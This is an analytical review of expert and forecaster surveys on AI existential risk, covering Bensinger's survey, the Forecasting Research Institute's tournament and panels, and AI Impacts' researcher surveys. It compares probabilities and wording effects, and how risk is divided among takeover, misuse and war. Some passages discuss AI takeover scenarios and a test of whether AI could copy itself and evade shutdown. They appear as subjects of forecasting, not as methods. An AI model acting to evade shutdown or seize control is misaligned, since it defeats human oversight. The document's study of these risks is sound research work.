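Several respondents explained the gap between their two answers by what might happen after the research succeeds. A governance researcher at FHI answered 10% and 12%, because the people who build advanced AI might not follow what the research tells them to do. A technical researcher at OpenAI, who answered 15% and 30%, had imagined the ten thousand researchers handing a blueprint to builders who might ignore it. If the researchers built the first human-level system themselves, this respondent's answer to question 1 would rise to about 30%. For this respondent, half of the risk from misaligned AI depends on whether the people who understand safety also build the system.

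Others defined "research" differently. A respondent at Open Philanthropy, who answered 20% and 50%, thought work on deployment was very important but assumed it was not technical research. Someone with the same expectations who counted it as research would have reported a smaller gap between the two answers. A respondent at Berkeley, by contrast, included in question 1 failures to apply the research, and so answered 68% and 63%.

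A technical researcher at MIRI answered 26% and 66% and listed three reasons for the difference: the builder might apply the solution badly or not at all, safety might always reduce capability so that competition leads to disaster, or alignment might be impossible. Each calls for a different remedy. Regulators could force a careless builder to use a known solution. If safety reduces capability, competitors would need an agreement that stops any of them from gaining by leaving it out. If alignment is impossible, the only protection would be not to build such systems. The 40-point gap doesn't show how this person divided the risk among the three.

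The usefulness of a finished solution also depends on how much time people have to apply it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranks plans by how much political will they need. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled rise in AI capabilities. In Plan C, a leading company has only its lead of two to nine months to work on the problem. In Plan D, hardly anyone in charge supports the work, and a small team inside the company does it with limited computing power. A safety method that takes two years to put into practice could prevent a catastrophe under Plan A but be almost useless under Plan C.

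*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a forum post, cites Bensinger's two questions as an earlier attempt to improve on a single probability of doom. The post recommends asking separately how hard superintelligence is to handle and how competently humanity will handle it. Bensinger's questions only partly separate difficulty from competence, because a wide gap between the answers could mean either that the problem is too hard for any amount of research to solve or that people will ignore a good solution. The post also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who wants estimates that depend on what people do and would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction. One commenter objected that this question doesn't specify whose policy it means. Another noted that any policy leaves some probability of extinction, so respondents would need to know how much is acceptable.

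Some of the widest gaps have more to do with a broad reading of question 2 than with applying research. A governance researcher at FHI answered 10% and 50%, but the second answer included futures in which nobody builds AI advanced enough to bring about the best outcomes. On a narrower reading, it would be about 15%, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 5. A respondent at Open Philanthropy answered 15% and 50%, and included the possibility that human preferences are too incoherent for any AI to do more than shape them arbitrarily and then satisfy the result. Levine gives an extreme example of how a broad definition inflates a cause. If being over 15 counted as a risk factor for breast cancer, it could account for 100% of cases without helping to explain what causes the disease.

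The written reasons also come disproportionately from pessimists. Bensinger noticed that respondents who gave high probabilities left many more substantial comments, but did not know why.

### Reasons for the opposite order

All five people who gave a higher answer to question 1 than to question 2 had done a lot of technical research. Besides the Berkeley respondent who counted failures to apply such research, two thought that it could prevent catastrophes in which no AI disobeys anyone. One of them answered 10% and 5%, reasoning that a massive effort might find technical ways to overcome coordination failures, including those that lead to nuclear war. The other answered 73% and 70%, giving some weight to AI problems other than alignment that have technical solutions.

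The MIRI respondent who answered 98% and 96% explained the difference by a remote possibility that people would deliberately get a small amount of value out of a limited AI system. The system would do what they intended, so the case would not count under question 2, but the future would still be far worse than full alignment could have made it. The fifth person, also at MIRI, answered 80% and 70% without explaining why the first was higher, but asked whether what deployers "wanted" meant their current values or the values they would hold after reflection.

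These five answers are a warning against treating question 1 as a part of question 2.

### What two respondents should expect from research

Someone who is less worried about misaligned AI can still expect more from technical research. One respondent answered 20% to question 1 and 90% to question 2, and another answered 25% and 30%. The first thinks that even two million researcher-years would remove only 20 points of risk. At least 70 of the 90 points of misalignment risk would remain, so research alone could remove at most 22% of it. The second thinks the same effort would remove 25 points, which is 83% of the misalignment risk if all 25 come from misaligned AI. Comparing only their answers to question 2 would wrongly suggest that the first respondent had three times as much reason to fund alignment research.

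The more worried person may still have good reason to fund technical research. They explained that it was necessary but not sufficient, and that humanity needed a major effort on a much broader range of things. Question 1 asks what research would achieve with everything else unchanged, so the 20% is a poor measure of its value as part of a larger programme. Suppose this person thought that a major effort on everything, research included, would remove 80 points of risk. Without the research, most of that reduction might be lost, because the rest of the effort would fail.

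The less worried person's 25 points may overstate what research can do by itself. That respondent reasoned that a civilisation able to pause everything for such a huge project must be very willing to give up speed and competitive advantage, and could therefore remove most of the risk. Some of the 25 points therefore reflect the pause rather than the research. Bensinger had asked respondents to hold everything else fixed, but that is hard to imagine. Another respondent thought that a world with so much safety research would also put far more effort into governance and ethics. A forum reader who tried to predict the survey's results thought the ten thousand researchers would soon decide that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical, and would then do political science and moral philosophy but present it as technical safety.

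Levine makes a similar point about obesity. Persuading people to eat better and exercise would affect deaths very differently from removing the same amount of fat by liposuction, so there is no single number of deaths that "eliminating obesity" would prevent. Likewise, funding a safety research project with an ordinary grant while developers still race each other differs from the intervention the less worried respondent had in mind.

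The two respondents' answers to question 1 set a ceiling on what technical research could achieve by itself, but neither respondent's answers show how much good the next million dollars would do. The first thousand researcher-years might do most of the good, or very little until someone makes a breakthrough. A MIRI researcher who answered 50% and 70% used a lower ceiling, picturing alignment research going "much better" rather than an ideal civilisational effort, so their answer for the full two million researcher-years would presumably have been higher.

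### A failed prediction and a warning

Bensinger ran the survey partly to test his own prediction. In 2017 he had written that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Berkeley centre would give more than a 10% probability to a claim much like question 1. He repeated this in 2021 while criticising an analysis that he thought put the risk too low, and another researcher offered to bet against him. Of the 19 respondents who named one of these organisations and ticked at least one of the research boxes, only 11 (58%) gave more than 10%. Among those who had done technical research, 10 of 15 (67%) did. Bensinger said the failed prediction probably reflected changes in the field since 2017 but also cast some doubt on his original claim.

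He missed by less than the percentages suggest. Five of the 19 respondents answered exactly 10%, and if he had written "at least 10%", the result would have been 16 of 19, or 84%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a threshold set at one can make a near miss look like a clear failure. However, all five MIRI respondents gave answers above 10%, compared with only 6 of the other 14.

MIRI's influence is a more serious worry. Bensinger's colleagues at MIRI were known for their pessimism, and they made up about 15% of the people invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. Removing the five respondents who named MIRI lowers the means to 25% and 35% and the median for question 1 to 15%, but leaves the median for question 2 at 30%. Sixteen other people who gave single figures named no employer, and some of them may have worked at MIRI. Removing respondents also cannot correct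 for any effect Bensinger himself had on the answers. He warned that people who knew he thought the risk was high might have shifted their answers towards his, and that those who had followed the forum argument might have anchored on it.

These answers were unusually high. The 2020 survey asked for the probability of any existential catastrophe from AI, and got a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Bensinger's question 2 covered only misaligned AI, which the 2020 respondents considered about half the problem, yet it got a median of 30% and a mean of 40%. The respondents differed, and only one of the 43 people who named an employer in 2020 worked at MIRI. The answer formats also differed. The 2020 survey offered a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which Bensinger thought made low answers look normal. His own survey let people write any number.

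The wording may also have affected the answers. A member of the 2020 team thought that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an existential catastrophe, even though the two phrases were supposed to mean the same thing. Bensinger would have counted the loss of a tenth of the future's potential, while Toby Ord's definition requires that very little of it remains. One respondent was unsure whether to include a future that was wonderful but could have been far better, and answered 20% to both questions as a compromise.

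The respondents had little confidence in their numbers. One spent about three minutes on the question, and the Berkeley respondent who answered 68% and 63% said a change of mood could easily shift the figures by tens of percentage points. Such a change would probably move both answers in the same direction, so the ranking of a person's answers is likely to be more reliable than their size.

The safety researcher Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind and had commented on a draft of the questions, called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust". Shah (2021), in *[AN #152]: How we’ve overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, an issue of an alignment research newsletter, told readers not to link to the survey while claiming that experts predict a 30% chance of doom. He saw the 2020 respondents' disagreement about which scenarios were likely as another reason not to take these totals too seriously.

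PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, has used the survey in roughly the way Shah feared. Its *List of p(doom) values* includes a figure for "AI Safety Researchers", described as the mean from 44 of them in 2021, among the estimates of individual scientists and executives. The single figure doesn't show which of the two questions people were answering, and 16 of the 44 had not ticked the box for technical safety research. Another PauseAI page gives both medians and mentions the huge variation, in a sentence that matches Shah's summary almost word for word, but leaves out the warning that followed.

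## Forecasting panels on AI's share of all catastrophic risk

The surveys of 2020 and 2021 compared AI disasters only with one another, and they went to people who had chosen to work on AI risk. Other studies compare AI with nuclear war and pandemics and survey a wider range of people. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an early and informal example, collected best guesses about disasters before 2100 from participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. The median guess for human extinction overall was 19%. The medians for extinction from particular causes were 5% each for superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 4% for all wars together, and 2% for the worst engineered pandemic.

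AI therefore had about a quarter of the total. But participants also guessed how likely each danger was to kill at least a million or a billion people, and AI's rank depended heavily on the number of deaths.

| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
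| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Participants rated AI the second least likely of the eight listed dangers to kill a million people, but tied for the most likely to kill everyone. They seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill the rest, while a natural pandemic would almost certainly leave survivors. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers not to rely on the figures, partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Several participants also added a totalitarian world government to the list, though it might kill few people compared with the other dangers in the table.

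### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, and 80 experts in fields such as AI and biology. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win money for persuading others. The institute counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%.

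Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the superforecasters' medians for each cause.

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. As in 2008, AI ranked higher when the question was about outcomes with more deaths.

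The share of extinction risk that the forecasters gave to AI is harder to determine, because the institute asked about the total separately and the named causes add up to less than half of it. AI is 38% of the stated total but about 80% of the sum of the causes. The gap of half a percentage point might represent dangers nobody named, like the "other" option in the 2020 survey, or it might arise only because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. The pathogen figures also come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that open discussion of engineered plagues could spread dangerous ideas.

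The tournament's AI experts, about 30 people, put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI at 12% and of extinction caused by AI at 3%. AI therefore accounts for 60% of the experts' total risk of catastrophe and half of their total risk of extinction, though the totals presumably come from a wider group. The AI experts were far more worried about AI than the superforecasters were, but some of the difference was general pessimism. Their median for extinction from nuclear weapons was 0.55%, according to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement. That is seven times the superforecasters' figure, compared with eight times for AI. Across the whole tournament, people who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so a person's shares are a better measure of their concern about AI in particular than their raw probabilities are.

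The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. Readers of the announcement point out that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out before the end.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070, defining it as AI cheap and capable enough to replace all human labour or transform the economy to a similar degree. Among those who replied, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for experts. The pace of AI progress therefore strongly affected both groups' forecasts, but the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters' when both assumed AGI by 2070.

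Participants also divided hypothetical resources among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers' time. Superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were the likelier cause of a catastrophe. When the institute asked them after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, they put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded. If so, they were considering where the next dollar would help most, as a funder should, rather than dividing the money in proportion to risk.

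The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 short-range questions that had resolved by September 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was a gold-medal performance by AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

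Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that nothing would change. The institute also found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and how much long-term risk they saw. The superforecasters' misses are therefore not good evidence that their low estimates of AI risk are wrong too. The misses matter mainly for what they imply about the pace of AI. A superforecaster who now expects AGI much sooner should raise their risk estimate, perhaps about fourfold based on their own conditional answers, but it would still be well below the experts' estimate.

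### What divided the worried from the skeptical

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument in the tournament hardly moved either side. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the project an adversarial collaboration, because people who disagreed worked together to find out why. Eleven participants were "concerned" researchers, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. The other eleven were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

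Over eight weeks, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to recent AI, not to anything the skeptics had said.

The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not mainly due to misunderstanding. They expected different things to happen by 2030, but this explained little of the gap between their risk estimates. The best question they found about that period was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this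 a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. For a typical pair of opponents, whose estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe were 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points on average. Most of the narrowing would happen if testers found no such abilities, because the concerned participant would then lower their estimate slightly.

More of the disagreement was about the longer term. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics thought that difficulties with robotics and many uncommon, awkward tasks would hold AI back, or that people would decide not to deploy it widely. They also doubted that AI systems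 would often acquire goals that led to human extinction, or that even an advanced system could easily kill everyone.

The underlying disagreement was about what counts as evidence. Skeptics reasoned from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought this difference in trust followed from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to supply a theory, while a skeptic can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Both points seem partly right, but neither is enough to determine how much weight the concerned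 group's argument deserves.

The gap shrank when the institute asked about milder outcomes and longer periods.

| Outcome | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Any of a set of bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the same set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

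The bad outcomes include extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives below 4 out of 10. The concerned and the skeptics nearly agree on the risk over a thousand years, but the concerned expect almost all of the danger this century, while the skeptics spread it over the whole period. Nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead, so this agreement may not mean much. One skeptic thought the disagreement should make no difference to policy, since even a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity was far too high.

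Less noticed is that the two sides also divided the risk of extinction differently by cause.

| Cause of human extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings it about intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI brings it about unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| Humans use AI to bring it about | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Misuse accounts for about 3% of the sum of the concerned group's medians and half of the sum of the skeptics'. The skeptics were far less worried than the concerned group about AI systems acting against human wishes, and somewhat less worried about people misusing them. But they gave a higher chance, 4% compared with 2%, that misuse of AI would make life as bad as that rating of 4 out of 10 by 2100. These splits are rough because each group had only eleven people, and the institute notes that members of each group disagreed about which dangers were most likely. Still, the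 two groups would probably want quite different work done even if they agreed on how much to spend.

### Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, along with members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. That wave kept the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, which now means over 800 million deaths within five years.

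Panelists gave separate forecasts for two versions of the near future. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's forecasts for an AI catastrophe were:

| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
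| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that speed matters because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Speed is therefore an important part of the risk, although no list of scenarios includes it as a separate item. However, the 8-point difference by 2100 doesn't quite measure how much slowing AI down would change the risk. A world with fast AI progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways, such as how fiercely companies compete, and a government that slowed AI down wouldn't change all of them.

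Each column assumes a particular scenario, so neither is the panel's overall forecast. *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts in 2025 gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 23% and the slow one 28%, which leaves about half for something in between. If the risk in that middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be between 4% and 8%. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians, and because the 2025 question was about which scenario panelists would later judge the best match.

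Experts may also have given the rapid scenario too little weight. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. But most of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting, and a spring 2026 forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) already looks cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI system would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours four times out of five. A model from the AI company Anthropic reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The rapid scenario also requires very capable robots, so progress in software doesn't settle which column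 applies.

### How AI's share is calculated

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for AI. Dividing one by the other gives 67%. That would be an unreliable way to find what share of the risk experts attribute to AI, because the median answers to two questions can come from different people. The institute instead divided each person's own answers and then took the median of the results:

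Share for one person = that person's P(AI catastrophe) / that person's P(catastrophe from any cause)

Three invented experts show the difference. Ann puts the risk from AI at 2% and the total risk at 20%, Ben puts them at 10% and 12%, and Carla at 12% and 15%. The medians are 10% for AI and 15% for the total, as in the survey. AI's share of the total is 10% for Ann, 83% for Ben and 80% for Carla, so the median share is 80%. If their totals were instead 15%, 40% and 13%, both medians would stay the same but the median share would fall to 25%.

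In the real data, the median share with rapid progress was 67%, so the two methods happen to agree. With slow progress, it was roughly 30%. If an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance under slow progress and that is 30% of the total risk, the total is about 7%, and dangers other than AI account for about 5 percentage points. They also account for about 5 points under rapid progress. As far as medians can be trusted here, experts seem to think that faster AI progress adds danger from AI without much changing the other dangers.

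Like the averages in the 2020 survey, the median share counts everyone equally, whether they think a catastrophe is likely or almost impossible. It also depends on which catastrophes each person attributes to AI. The institute's summary uses both "directly caused by AI" and "AI-related", and a nuclear war that began with a mistaken AI warning might be AI-related without being directly caused by AI. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Those who gave it a small share saw the other dangers as serious by themselves. Some of this disagreement is about classification, since two people could assign the same probabilities to the same wars and plagues while only one of them attributes those events to AI.

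A skeptic in the 2023 collaboration had made the entanglement argument explicitly. Under the question's wording, a disaster counted if it would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. Because people would be using AI so widely, the skeptic could think of almost nothing except an asteroid that might kill 60% of humanity without qualifying. Under a rule like that, a high share for AI could support spending on nuclear diplomacy or vaccine stockpiles just as well as spending on AI systems themselves.

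### Smaller disasters

Wave 9 does not break down the 10% by type of AI catastrophe, but it reports which causes panelists expected for a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this event a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event ever happens, it is as likely as not to happen by 2035.

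The causes they mentioned most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted weapons came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation of AI by humans. The institute lists cyberattacks separately from weaponisation, although most people would call both misuse, so misuse as a whole may rank higher than either does alone. The money threshold also makes it easier for cyberattacks to qualify, because they can cost billions without killing anyone.

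The absence of takeover from this list doesn't show how likely a takeover is, because an event that needs only 50 deaths to qualify will usually be an accident or an attack of a familiar kind. Similarly, a disaster with a million deaths in the 2008 survey was usually a war or a natural pandemic. Small disasters could even make large ones less likely. Some panelists expected early disasters to push governments into adopting protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

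### What a count of deaths leaves out

Wave 9 and the tournament count an event as a catastrophe only if more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. A takeover, a permanent dictatorship or a gradual loss of control need not kill that many people, so both could miss them. The 2023 collaboration could miss them too. It used the term "existential catastrophe" but counted only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population under a million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year for a million years.

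Applying a death threshold to Maria's earlier 20% removes her 4 points for gradual loss of control. If the peacetime takeover kills few people, its 6 points are removed too, and the remaining 10 are 40% takeover, 30% war and 30% misuse. War and misuse originally had 15% each. If the peacetime takeover kills everyone, its points stay, and the total share for takeover rises from 50% to 63%. A death threshold therefore always excludes a slow decline, but its effect on takeover's share depends on how many people the AI kills.

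In 2023, Paul Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future, but only 20 percentage points of that involved the death of most people. Counting only those deaths would leave out half of the 22 points he assigned to AI takeover and all 15 he assigned to miscellaneous disasters such as a permanent dystopia.

The threshold also covers disasters that are not existential. A plague that killed 15% of the world's population and was over in three years would count in full, although humanity would very probably recover. This increases the share of risk attributed to war, misuse and dangers outside AI. The Delphi study announced in *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* uses a definition of catastrophe that is not limited to deaths.

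Another question in Wave 9 covers the spread of authoritarian government, one harm that death counts leave out. The Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. With no assumption about the pace of AI, the median expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight (the US, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada) would become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that the total would reach five or more. Panelists who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress would strengthen tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

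The 25% can't be added to the 10% for mass death or compared directly with it. Countries have recovered from authoritarian rule before, and a country can become authoritarian without anyone using AI to seize power. But even if only one such case in ten became permanent and spread across the world, that would add 2.5 percentage points of existential risk by 2040. A survey that counts only deaths would miss all of it.

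## Surveys of AI researchers at large, and the same question put to language models

Most people who build AI are neither safety researchers nor professional forecasters. Since 2016, Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, have surveyed them about what they expect from their field. The surveys' question about human extinction also covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so it includes takeovers that kill few people, which a question defined by a minimum number of deaths would miss.

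Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the October 2023 survey wave in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They emailed everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They had about 18,500 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on risk, the researchers paid respondents $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. This seems to have worked fairly well, since only 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, those who had thought little or very little about these effects gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5%.

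The group ran another wave in 2024, but in October 2025 the FAQ still listed its results as "coming soon", and they don't seem to have appeared since. So the latest published answers are three years old, and the respondents might answer differently now.

### Three wordings of the extinction question

Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of the question and gave each respondent one of them at random.

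| What the respondent gave a probability for | Replies | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Only the second version names a cause, so dividing its answer by the first version's should give the share of the risk that comes from loss of control. The result is 200% with the medians and 120% with the means.

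A share above 100% is impossible. If humans cannot control an advanced AI system and it wipes them out, then AI advances have caused human extinction. Every catastrophe that counts under the second version therefore counts under the first, which also includes such things as a plague that terrorists design with AI. For any consistent person:

P(catastrophe from loss of control) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI advances of any kind)

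If everyone in a group follows this rule, it also holds for the group's median and mean. Different people answered the two versions, so a difference between their answers doesn't by itself show that anyone was inconsistent. But people were assigned to the versions at random, so the groups should differ only by chance. By a standard calculation, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.2 points between the means less than 1% of the time. The 2022 wave also had medians of 5% and 10%, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%, although only about 150 people answered each version.

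The medians make the effect look larger than it was. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5% to 10%. The share of people who answered 10% or more was only four percentage points higher for the second version, but this put that share above half and doubled the median.

Naming loss of control probably made a catastrophe easier to picture, and people often raise their estimate of an event when someone spells out how it could happen. Some respondents may also have misread the second version as asking how likely extinction would be if humans lost control, which could well be higher than the answer to the first version.

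Grace and colleagues call the answers to the three versions mostly consistent. That is fair for their main purpose, learning whether ordinary AI researchers consider the risk negligible. Most do not, and a three-point wording effect doesn't change that. But the effect is large enough to hide whatever risk respondents saw in misuse or war, so comparing the two versions can't show how much of the risk they attributed to loss of control.

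The format of the answer may affect the results even more than the wording of the question. All respondents were also asked to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, well below the 14% to 19% that the direct questions produced, even though this question assumed that such machines would exist. Respondents had to take every point they gave to the worst outcome from a better one, which may have discouraged high answers. Some may also have counted disempowerment as "bad" rather than "extremely bad".

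Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took the survey and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it asked about extinction without specifying the mechanism. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern. The second version of the question does name a mechanism, though a very broad one. But the complaint is partly fair, and AI Impacts also concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction and how much for disempowerment, and that the two words may bring different causes to mind.

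### Rating eleven scenarios by concern

Researchers' fears look very different in the same survey when the question is about concern instead of probability. A random subset of 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The percentages below are the shares who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
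|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

The two scenarios closest to a misaligned AI takeover rank lower. Grace and colleagues ordered all eleven scenarios by their share of "extreme" ratings, and a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe came seventh. AI systems with the wrong goals becoming powerful and reducing humans' role in decisions came tenth, just below mass automation that leaves most people economically powerless.

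A scenario can deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both, and Grace and colleagues say that they cannot separate these reasons with their data. Almost everyone expects AI to spread some false information, for example, while far fewer expect an AI catastrophe, which would be much worse. These ratings alone therefore do not show that AI researchers want work on misuse and propaganda much more than work on alignment.

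Respondents also gave opinions about research effort, but these don't divide it among the possible causes either. Seventy percent thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, but the question's examples of such research included policy work on spreading AI's benefits, so it combines technical alignment with governance. Another question described the worry that an advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. These views are consistent if, for example, someone thinks that nobody can make much progress until more advanced systems exist.

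### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue against asking researchers for probabilities, because doing so treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and conceals how varied and uncertain their views are. They asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

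O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. They put the response rate at 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which counts only the surveys analysed. Both rates are lower than the 2023 survey's, and O'Donovan and colleagues expect that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply.

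Of those who took part, 3,718 wrote an answer to the open question. The team read the answers and sorted them by hand into about fifty categories, with up to three for each answer. These are some of the results:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
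| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development of superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |
| International competition and conflict | 0.2% |

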